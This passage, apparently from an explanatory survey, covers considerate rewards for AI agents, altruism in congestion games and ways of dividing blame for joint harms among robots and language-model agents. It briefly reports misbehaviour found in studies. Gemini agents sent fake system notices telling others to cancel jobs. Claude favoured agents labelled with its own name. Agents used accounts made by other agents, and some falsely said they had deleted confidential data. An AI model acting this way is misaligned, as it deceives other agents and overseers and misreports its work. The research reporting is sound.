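| On its hook, as at the start | 7 | 7 | 2 | 5.3 | 7 | 5.3 |
| By the door | 1 | 1 | 9 | 3.7 | 9 | 7.7 |
| In the middle of the room | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6.3 |

If moving the drill takes no extra effort, Ana's robot puts it by the door under the average version and in the middle under the worst-case version. Under the no-credit version, it leaves the drill on the hook, because either move would lengthen Dev's robot's walk. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues illustrate the same pattern with agents that leave a doll for one another.

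The worst-case version doesn't depend on how likely each possibility is, so a fourth robot with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing would count as much as Ben's. The no-credit version uses the starting state as its baseline, which is reasonable here because nobody else acts until the agent has finished.

If the others' expected rewards are negative, an agent might put off the penalty by never finishing. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that an optimal agent will still finish if it receives a negative reward at every step, doesn't discount the future, and can always finish.

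When agents act at the same time, the acting agent shares in the others' rewards at every step:

α₁ · r₁(s, a, s′) + Σᵢ αᵢ · Σⱼ P(rᵢⱼ) · rᵢⱼ(s, a, s′).

Here rᵢⱼ is the j-th guess at agent i's reward function, and each agent i has its own weight αᵢ.

### One key for two agents

The experiments used a small gridworld modelled on Minecraft. Two agents each had to make a box, which required wood, a hammer and the only key to the factory. Agents lost a point for each step.

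In the first experiment, the second agent entered after the first had left. With the weight α₂ set to 0, the first agent left with the key, so the second could not make its box. With a small positive weight, the first agent put the key back before leaving. At high weights, it left the key near the door where the second agent would enter and carried extra wood and a hammer to the factory, although it lost 12 points by leaving the wood. The two agents' total reward was highest at a middle weight. At higher weights, the first agent did work that the second could have done while losing no more points.

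In the second experiment, both agents were in the gridworld together, but only the first one learned. The second followed a fixed program.

| Weight on the second agent | First agent's score | Second agent's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

Returning the key lowers the first agent's score by 1 point and raises the second's by 90, so the first agent returns it once the weighted gain, 90α₂, is greater than 1. When the weight α₂ is above 1, the first agent also lets the second use the key first, which moves 8 points from the first agent to the second without changing the total. A very small weight was therefore enough to achieve the whole improvement in the total.

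High weights can also be wasteful. In the garden example described earlier, a weight of 1 on the owner was enough to make the agent walk round the flowers, sparing the owner a loss of 20 points. When the weight was 10, the agent built its 50-point fence.

These tests are now of mainly historical interest. They show that the formula works in a tiny world when the designer supplies everyone's rewards.

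### From gridworlds to language models

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024), in *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, applied the same reward to people with differing values. Their example is a robot chef in a student kitchen that should clean up after cooking, leave some milk for others and keep allergens out of other people's food. They suggest giving more weight to people who can expect the least, or having the members of each group vote on what the group values.

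Another version rewards the agent for leaving other agents able to start particular tasks. The weight α₂ sets the maximum number of points the agent will give up to keep a task possible. Alamdari and colleagues did not report new experiments.

Few researchers have trained language models to follow rewards of this kind. *MoralReason* (2025) describes work by Tennant and colleagues, who trained models on simple games with rewards drawn from utilitarian and duty-based ethics. The models applied what they had learned to other games, but *MoralReason* questions how far this generalises, because those games were so similar to the training games. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on example answers to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. The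 answers came from utility functions that included moral preferences, and all the answers assumed the same fixed beliefs.

Agents already make some sacrifices for one another without special training. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) tested five models in pairs. In one test, an agent had six 18-minute jobs that exactly filled its time on two shared processors. A second agent then arrived with six 3-minute jobs. In another test, an agent held enough capacity to run its own six batches of software tests, and a quarter of that capacity would have cleared the other agent's backlog of 12 smaller batches. The instructions did not mention sharing.

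| Model | Share of its own jobs it gave up | Sessions in which it gave test capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.7% | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 23.0% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.4% | 86% |
| Grok 4.3 | 33.9% | 88% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.5% | 98% |

An 18-minute slot fits about six 3-minute jobs, so giving up one in six (17%) could have been enough for the newcomer to finish everything. By that measure, most of the models gave up roughly the right amount on average.

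Claude's choice of whom to help was less reasonable. In a third test, two purchasing agents shared a budget. Claude gave money to GPT-5.5 in 51% of sessions when GPT-5.5 was labelled "Opus 4.8", but gave money to Opus 4.8 in only 15% of sessions when Opus 4.8 was labelled "GPT-5.5". Claude acted as if it had a larger αᵢ for agents with its own name, though no user had asked for this. Cassel and colleagues caution that such behaviour may not come from concern for the other agent. Paliskara and colleagues call for research on training agents to consider other agents and their users, which could at least make the weights deliberate.

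### Putting oneself in another's place

The considerate reward needs some source for the others' values. An earlier method used the agent's own. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, had an agent imagine swapping places with another agent and estimate how much reward it could earn there. The agent then chose actions by a weighted average:

β · (value of its own situation) + (1 − β) · (value of the other's situation, if the agent were in it).

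The weight β measures how selfish the agent is. In one gridworld, a robot shared a room with a wandering cat and earned a point for each step it survived. Either could harm the other in a collision. More selfish robots harmed the cat more often, which removed the only danger to themselves. Less selfish robots learned more slowly but eventually survived without harming the cat.

In the other gridworld, a robot and a person collected nine batteries. Each collector's first battery was worth 1 point, and each one after that was worth 0.1 less than the one before. If one collector took all nine, the total would be 5.4 points, while a split of five and four would total 7.4. The robot shared most equally when β was 0.5.

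Projection works in these cases because both parties gain and lose from the same things. Bussmann and colleagues point out that a robot may earn reward for plugging itself into a wall socket, while a cat does not. A robot that projected this reward onto the cat would judge that the cat was well off beside a socket. Similarly, Ana's agent would assume that Ben wanted prices for Lisbon. It might send him its finished list, count him as satisfied, and use up the calls he needed for Prague.

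### What the method assumes

**Others' goals.** Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues suggest learning what others value from observation, simulation or crowdsourcing, but they did not try to obtain realistic estimates. For a shared allowance, a rough estimate may be enough. Suppose a second look-up is worth 0.6 points to Ana, and a first look-up is worth 1 point to Ben. With equal weights, Ana's agent should leave a call unused if there is more than a 60% chance that somebody will need it for a first look-up. The agent only needs to know how often the allowance runs short, which it could estimate from the database's logs without knowing who Ben is or where he is going. A patient's need for a clinic appointment is much harder to estimate because it depends on private facts about their health.

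**A common scale.** If Ben's developer scored each hotel at 100 points instead of 1, Ana's agent would give Ben's calls a hundred times as much weight, although his need for them would be the same. Adjusting αᵢ can correct for this, but only if someone knows how the two scales compare. Voting avoids the problem because it uses only the order of people's preferences, but it leaves out how strongly they feel, so two people with a slight preference can outvote one with an urgent need.

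**Honest claims.** If an agent gives way to whoever seems neediest, others have a reason to exaggerate their need. In the test with shared processors, Grok asked for help in 23% of its runs as the newcomer, while the other models asked in at least 86%. Other agents gave up about 10% of their jobs when the newcomer was Grok, compared with 21% to 28% for the other models. In a scripted test, Cassel and colleagues changed only how distressed a struggling agent sounded. Claude kept to its own task when the agent expressed moderate distress or none, but was extremely likely to help when the agent expressed a lot.

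Some agents went further and lied. Gemini newcomers sent ten fake system notices telling the other agent to cancel its jobs. The recipients generally recognised these as fakes, but an exaggerated plea is harder to check. The worst-case version of F is especially vulnerable to exaggeration, because a single extreme claim can determine its value. It would be safer to rely on records of past use than on claims.

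In the experiment with one key, the second agent followed a fixed policy of taking the key whenever it was available. If both agents were learning and both had a weight above 1, each would prefer the other to go first. Nothing in the gridworld determines which of them should, so they may both wait and lose a point with every step. Two selfish agents would both want to go first, and whichever reached the key first would take it.

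### When every agent is considerate

Suppose that in the hotel case, with both agents starting at eight, each agent maximises its own score plus α times the other's. If Ben's agent looks up every hotel once, the weighted total for Ana's agent is 300 + 300α if it does the same and 320 + 200α if it looks up each hotel twice, so single look-ups are an equilibrium once α is above 0.2. If Ben's agent looks up every hotel twice, the total for Ana's agent is 240 + 240α if it does the same and 200 + 320α if it looks up each hotel once, so double look-ups remain an equilibrium until α reaches 0.5. Between those values, two agents that give weight to each other's scores can still end up with a combined 480 points instead of 600.

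With more agents and resources, consideration can make the worst equilibrium worse. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, study agents that minimise

(1 − α) · own cost + α · total cost,

which equals the agent's own cost plus α times everyone else's. For congestion games in which delay rises in a straight line, they credit Caragiannis and colleagues with proving that the price of anarchy is at most (5 + 4α)/(2 + α). This limit rises from 2.5 for selfish agents to 3 for agents that count everyone equally.

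The best equilibrium improves at the same time. According to *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context* (2013), the best equilibrium of selfish agents can cost up to 1.58 times the optimum, while agents that weigh everyone's costs equally always have an optimal equilibrium. If agents disregard their own costs altogether, even their best equilibrium can be arbitrarily bad.

An example from Chen and colleagues shows how considerate agents get stuck. The original has abstract resources, which can be thought of as servers. Each slow server (S1, S2, S3) delays an agent by 2 seconds for every agent using it, and each fast server (F1, F2, F3) by 1 second for every agent using it. Three agents each have two ways to do a job:

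| Agent | Short way | Long way |
|---|---|---|
| A | S1, F1 | S2, S3, F2 |
| B | S2, F2 | S1, S3, F3 |
| C | S3, F3 | S1, S2, F1 |

Suppose all three start with the long way and then switch one at a time.

| | A's delay | B's delay | C's delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All use the long way | 9 | 9 | 9 | 27 |
| A switches | 8 | 9 | 10 | 27 |
| B also switches | 6 | 5 | 10 | 21 |
| C also switches | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |

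A selfish agent A switches because doing so saves it a second. B and C then gain by switching too, and the agents reach the optimum. If A counts everyone equally, C's loss cancels A's one-second gain, so A has no reason to move. The total stays at three times the optimum because the benefit of A's move appears only after the others respond.

On these servers, any α below 1 would make A switch. But Chen and colleagues show that for every α, adjusting the delay of the slow servers produces a network where agents can get stuck, with a total as high as the limit allows.

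Altruism works better in simpler games. If each agent picks just one server and all agents have the same choice of servers, the price of anarchy falls from 4/3 to 1 as α rises from 0 to 1. This assumes that agents don't choose at random. If ten agents each pick one of ten identical servers at random, their expected total delay is 19 units, compared with 10 when each has its own server. No agent, however altruistic, can reduce the expected total by changing only its own choice.

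A considerate minority can also make things worse. Suppose 100 people and 20 autonomous vehicles want to make the same trip. The main road takes as many minutes as there are cars on it. People can instead use a back road that always takes 60 minutes, and the vehicles can use a ring road that always takes 90. If everyone is selfish, 60 cars use the main road and every trip takes an hour. An altruistic vehicle on the main road would count its own 60 minutes plus the one minute it adds to each of the other 59 trips. That total is more than 90, so it takes the ring road. People then switch from the back road to the main road until it takes 60 minutes again. The vehicles' passengers each lose half an hour, and nobody else's trip gets shorter.

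Hill and Brown (2024), in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, prove that additional altruists never increase total travel time under two conditions. The network is formed by joining roads end to end or side by side, and all drivers can use every route, including any combination of connecting roads. In the example, vehicles with access to the back road would have taken it and lost nothing.

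These results support using a small weight on others as the default. Raising α from 0 to 0.1 increases the limit on the price of anarchy only from 2.5 to about 2.57, and an agent with that weight would still return the key. That weight would not be enough in the hotel case, where double look-ups stop being an equilibrium only when α is above 0.5. For problems like that, having the database give each user 300 calls seems safer than relying on higher weights.

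## Dividing responsibility for a joint harm

Three warehouse robots, A, B and C, carry shelves along a narrow corridor. People can squeeze past one large shelf but not two, so two robots carrying large shelves block the corridor, even though testing any one robot alone would reveal no problem. If the blockage causes 10 points of harm, anyone who wants to train the robots to avoid it, or to bill their owners for it, has to decide how many points to assign to each robot.

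### The difference reward

For agent i and a group outcome G, the difference reward mentioned earlier is

Dᵢ = G(all agents) − G(all agents except i).

Suppose only A and B carry large shelves. Removing either one clears the corridor, so each is charged 10 points and C is charged nothing. The charges add up to 20, twice the harm. If all three carry large shelves, removing any one leaves the other two blocking the corridor, so none of them is charged for the same harm.

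The advantage of this rule is that an agent can raise its own score only by improving the group's outcome. The second term doesn't depend on what agent i does, so when i changes its action, Dᵢ changes by exactly as much as G.

Wolpert and Tumer, who had published on the general problem since 1999, applied this approach to network routers in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011). Their early version is known as the wonderful life utility, after the film in which a man sees his town as it would be without him. They observed that a router sending packets by the shortest path ignores the side effects on other routers' traffic. In their simulations, the cost per packet was up to 32% higher with shortest-path routing than with their method, which almost always avoided Braess's paradox.

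### The Shapley value

In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed another way to divide a joint result. Suppose the robots enter the corridor one at a time, and each is assigned the harm it adds on entering. A robot's Shapley value is the average harm it is assigned over all possible orders of entry.

If all three carry large shelves, the second to enter always adds the full 10 points. Each robot is second in a third of the orders, so each is charged 10/3. If only A and B carry large shelves, whichever of them enters later adds the 10 points, so A and B are charged 5 each and C is charged nothing.

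Shapley charges always add up to the total harm, but they can take a lot of computation. An exact calculation may need the harm done by every possible group of robots, about 33 million groups for 25 robots and about 10³⁰ for 100. Sampling the orders in which robots are added gives an estimate, and the calculation can be simplified when the robots are interchangeable.

### Blame for what each robot could have changed

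Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, designed a method for cases like the corridor, which is their own example. It has four steps:

1. Each robot works out the best policy for its own task.
2. A central monitor calculates the joint penalty for what the robots do together. Its designers give it a model of the harm, or it learns one from people's feedback.
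3. If the penalty exceeds a set tolerance, the monitor divides it among the robots.
4. Each robot plans again with its share as a second objective. The task still comes first, so the robot considers only plans that do the task as well as possible, or within a set allowance of that, and picks the one with the lowest penalty.

Robot i's share of the joint penalty R is

Bᵢ = R · bᵢ / Σⱼ bⱼ, where bᵢ = ½[R_max + ε + (R − Rᵢ)].

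R_max is the largest possible joint penalty, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Rᵢ is the lowest penalty possible if we changed only the attributes of robot i that contribute to the harm. In the corridor example, that attribute is the robot's load, because the harm depends on how many robots there carry large shelves.

If all three carry large shelves, changing one load leaves the penalty at 10. Each b is then ½(10 + 0) = 5, and each robot is charged 10/3. If only A and B carry them, b is ½(10 + 10) = 10 for A and B but still 5 for C. The 10 points are then divided among A, B and C in the ratio 10 : 10 : 5.

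| Charges to A, B and C | Difference reward | Shapley value | 2024 formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three carry large shelves | 0, 0, 0 | 3.3, 3.3, 3.3 | 3.3, 3.3, 3.3 |
| Only A and B do | 10, 10, 0 | 5, 5, 0 | 4, 4, 2 |

C did nothing to block the corridor and could not have cleared it, but R_max gives every robot a share. The problem gets worse in larger groups. If two of 25 robots block the corridor, the formula assigns 0.74 points to each of them and 0.37 to each of the other 23, so the bystanders bear 85% of the blame.

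Rustagi and Saisubramanian include R_max to keep a robot's blame from becoming negative or exceeding the joint penalty. Leaving it out would give the Shapley charges in both rows of this example, and negative values could count as zero.

The charge to C matters less in training than it would if C had to pay it in money. C is charged 2 points without a large shelf and 3.3 points with one, so a robot that compares the two charges exactly will still prefer to go without the shelf.

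### Tests of the method

Rustagi and Saisubramanian simulated teams of up to 100 robots collecting underwater samples near coral, cooking in a kitchen, and moving shelves in a warehouse. Their method led to lower penalties than the alternatives in all three settings, even when only the most-blamed half of the team changed its plans. For 100 robots, the calculation took 4 minutes in the coral setting, 12 minutes in the warehouse and almost three and a half hours in the kitchen.

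They also tested two small wheeled robots on a floor plan where some side effects were unavoidable. Harmful encounters fell from 40% with no remedy to 10% with a version of their method that also learned from hypothetical cases. The rate was 39% with a difference reward and 47% with a version of Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues' considerate reward.

These comparisons probably make the 2024 method look better than it should. The difference-reward baseline compared a robot's load with the most harmful alternative load rather than with the robot's absence, so it could understate the harm the robot might have prevented. The considerate formula, as printed, adds the other robots' share of the penalty to the reward instead of subtracting it. If that isn't a misprint, the result is weak evidence about the original method.

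The simulated penalty also grew with the logarithm of the number of robots involved, so a single robot did some harm and each further robot added less. Because removing a robot always reduced the penalty a little, the simulations never included the case where difference rewards fail completely.

An earlier method avoids dividing the blame by having neighbouring robots choose their actions jointly. *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems Using Distributed Coordination* (Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2024) does this with a technique called distributed constraint optimisation. One robot in each group keeps a table of how harmful each combination of actions is. Every robot tells its neighbours which actions its own task allows, and together they pick the least harmful combination.

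In one test, robots pushing boxes made a loud noise if neighbours pushed at the same time. When six robots chose jointly, they removed about 60% of the side effects, compared with about 50% when each group split the penalty equally and its members learned separately. Seven robots choosing jointly on a larger floor removed 90%, but they gave up 36% of the task performance they were allowed to sacrifice, compared with 3% to 7% in the smaller teams. Choudhury and colleagues tested no more than seven robots, and Rustagi and Saisubramanian consider the technique intractable for large problems.

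Later work from the same group addresses a different problem and doesn't divide blame. *Multi-Robot Coordination for Planning under Context Uncertainty* (Rustagi, Wray and Saisubramanian, 2026) keeps the ranking of objectives, but its robots work together to find out which ranking applies, for instance whether they are near coral and should put the environment before speed.

### Two assumptions that limit the 2024 method

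The central monitor must see what every robot is carrying, and each robot must accept its penalty and plan again. A warehouse company can arrange this for its own fleet. If the robots belonged to three companies, any company's robots could ignore the monitor and finish their deliveries as before.

Rustagi and Saisubramanian also assume that side effects don't hinder any robot's task. In their model, a robot's progress depends only on its own position and actions, so two large shelves can block a person but never a third robot. This excludes congestion, depletion and interference, which harm another agent by making its task slower or impossible.

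Putting tasks first is much easier to defend under this assumption, because no robot's task competes with another's. In the hotel case, the second look-ups are part of Ana's task, so an agent that put her task strictly first would still use all 600 calls, however large the penalty for leaving Ben with none.

### The toll in another form

Difference rewards do apply to congestion. If n agents use a road or server and each incurs a cost c(n), the total cost is n · c(n). Without one of them it would be (n − 1) · c(n − 1), if the others made the same choices. The difference is

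n · c(n) − (n − 1) · c(n − 1) = c(n) + (n − 1)[c(n) − c(n − 1)].

The first term is the agent's own delay, and the second is the delay it causes the others. With many small users, the second term becomes the congestion toll. For example, suppose three agents share a server, and each waits 2 seconds for every agent using it, including itself. Each waits 6 seconds, for a total of 18. Without one of them, the other two would wait 4 seconds each, for a total of 8. The difference of 10 seconds is that agent's own 6-second wait plus the 2 seconds it adds for each of the others.

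Wolpert and Tumer treat tolls as a special case of giving agents new goals. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) likewise describes Pigou's toll as a change to the agents' reward, and points out that a better optimiser would not close the gap between selfish agents and a planner.

Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Sequential Route Recommendation for System-Optimal Traffic Assignment*, trained a central program to recommend routes. They scored each recommendation by the traveller's own time plus the delay it added for others. On a Braess network with six travellers, the program learned to leave the extra link empty, and each trip took 83 minutes, compared with 92 at the selfish equilibrium. On a network with 1,700 travellers, total travel time was within 0.35% of the optimum, while selfish routing was 4% above it.

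Everyone in these simulations followed the recommendations. On the Braess network, a traveller who ignored the recommendation and took the link would have saved 2 minutes but added 26 minutes to the group's total travel time. Unlike a recommendation alone, a toll would remove this incentive.

Difference rewards give an agent the same incentives as weighing everyone's costs equally, because both make it choose whatever lowers the total. They therefore share the weakness described earlier, that agents can get stuck at up to three times the optimal total cost.

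Difference rewards should be easier to learn from than the altruistic rewards in Csömör, because they leave out the part of the outcome that would have been the same without the vehicle. That removes much of the noise from other vehicles' choices. None of the objectives tested in Csömör was a difference reward.

### Credit and blame in teams of language models

Developers now use similar rules to train teams of language-model agents, mostly to divide credit for success. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) bases each agent's credit on the Shapley value. Accuracy on a set of multi-step questions rose from 47.0% to 50.8% when both the planning agent and the agents under it received this credit, but reached at most 48.0% when only one of the two roles did. *COSAC* (2026) credits each agent in a sequence for its effect on the agents that act after it.

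It is hard to determine which agent caused a failure. The usual test, described in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), is whether the run would have succeeded if one agent's action at one step had been corrected. When several actions pass this test, researchers by convention blame the earliest.

Under this convention, whichever of A and B entered the corridor first would take all the blame, even though the second could have seen that it was occupied. If all three carried large shelves, no single correction would have cleared the corridor, so nobody would be to blame. The convention is reasonable for debugging, where an engineer needs one place to start, but not for deciding who should pay.

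Existing tools often fail even at this simpler task. *It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows* (2026), citing work by Chen and colleagues, reports that these tools find the decisive step in only about a third of failed runs, even with a full record. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that accuracy tends to fall as the record gets longer. Starting by picking out suspicious steps raised accuracy in naming the responsible agent by 11 percentage points on average.

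*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case where its method confused the agents that triggered a penalty with those that avoided it, an error that resembles the charge to robot C.

Developers can sometimes correct agents without dividing the blame. *The Helpful Agent Problem* tested automatic feedback for coding agents whose favours had broken another team's software. One version listed every file edited in the last round, and another identified the exact change that broke the tests. The results suggest that such feedback can help agents keep granting favours, but in safer ways. This approach works for a broken test, which has a specific cause, but not when any two of three robots would have blocked a corridor.

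### Agents with different owners

A company can train its own robots with an imperfect formula for dividing blame, because all the penalties stay inside the company. When the agents have different owners, each penalty becomes a claim for money that people will dispute.

An owner's charge can depend on whether robots are assessed separately or grouped by owner. Suppose all three robots carry large shelves, and one owner runs two of them. If each robot is assessed separately, that owner owes nothing under the difference reward and 6.7 points under the Shapley value. If the two robots count as one party, the owner owes all 10 points under both rules, since those two would have blocked the corridor by themselves. When robots are assessed separately under the difference reward, an owner could also escape a charge by sending an extra robot. With two large-shelf robots, the charge is 10 points for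 each, but adding a third reduces every charge to zero.

An account doesn't reliably show which agent is using it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes agents using GitHub accounts that other agents had created.

**Records** are necessary because every rule here compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) describes failure attribution as working from the complete record of a run, but when several companies' agents meet, each company may hold only its own part of that record. Darapaneni and colleagues propose an auditable chain from source data to an action and its effects, with an entry for every handoff between agents. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) instead proposes building traces of each agent's contribution into the text the agents generate.

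An agent's own account of what it did isn't enough. *Agents of Chaos* reports that some agents said they had deleted confidential information that was still accessible. The operator of a shared service is usually a better source, because it can log requests as they arrive. In the corridor example, a door sensor that recorded each robot and the size of its shelf would be enough.

**Liability** rules decide who pays for a harm, and so whether anyone has a reason to prevent it. Suppose the three robots have different owners and all carry large shelves, and an owner loses 3 points if its robot waits outside. To prevent 10 points of harm, two robots would have to wait, and their owners would lose 6 points in total. The table shows what one owner loses if all three robots enter, and what that owner would lose if only its robot waited.

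| Rule | Cost of entering with the others | Cost of waiting alone | Does waiting pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference reward | 0 | 3 | No |
| Shapley value | 3.3 | 3 | Yes |
| 2024 formula | 3.3 | 5, including a charge of 2 | No |

Under the Shapley rule, once one robot waits, the other two face charges of 5 points each, so a second one waits too and the corridor stays clear. Under the 2024 formula, a robot that waits is still charged 2 points for the harm the others do, which removes its incentive to wait. Even under the Shapley rule, all three robots would enter if waiting lost each of them 4 points, although two of them could prevent 10 points of harm by giving up 8 points in total.

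Many countries also apply joint and several liability, which lets the injured party collect the whole amount from any one of those responsible. Whoever pays then has to recover the others' shares. People in the corridor can therefore be compensated even when some of the robots can't be traced, but the owner who is easiest to identify may end up paying for everyone, which gives owners a reason to stay anonymous.

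None of these rules settles whether people or robots have the prior right to the corridor. As in Coase's case of the wall and the chimneys, someone has to decide that before calling the blockage a harm that the robots' owners must pay for. *Agents of Chaos* calls for protocols on who is responsible when autonomous systems cause harm. Reid and colleagues warn that failures between agents can be beyond the reach of any single organisation's controls.

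If somebody controls the entrance, an entry fee can serve much of the purpose of liability. Suppose the warehouse charged 10 points to any robot that entered with a large shelf while another was inside. Two of the three robots would wait, whether they lost 3 points or 4 by waiting. The warehouse would need a sensor and a way to collect payment, but it would not need to know which robots shared an owner or work out what would have happened without each one.
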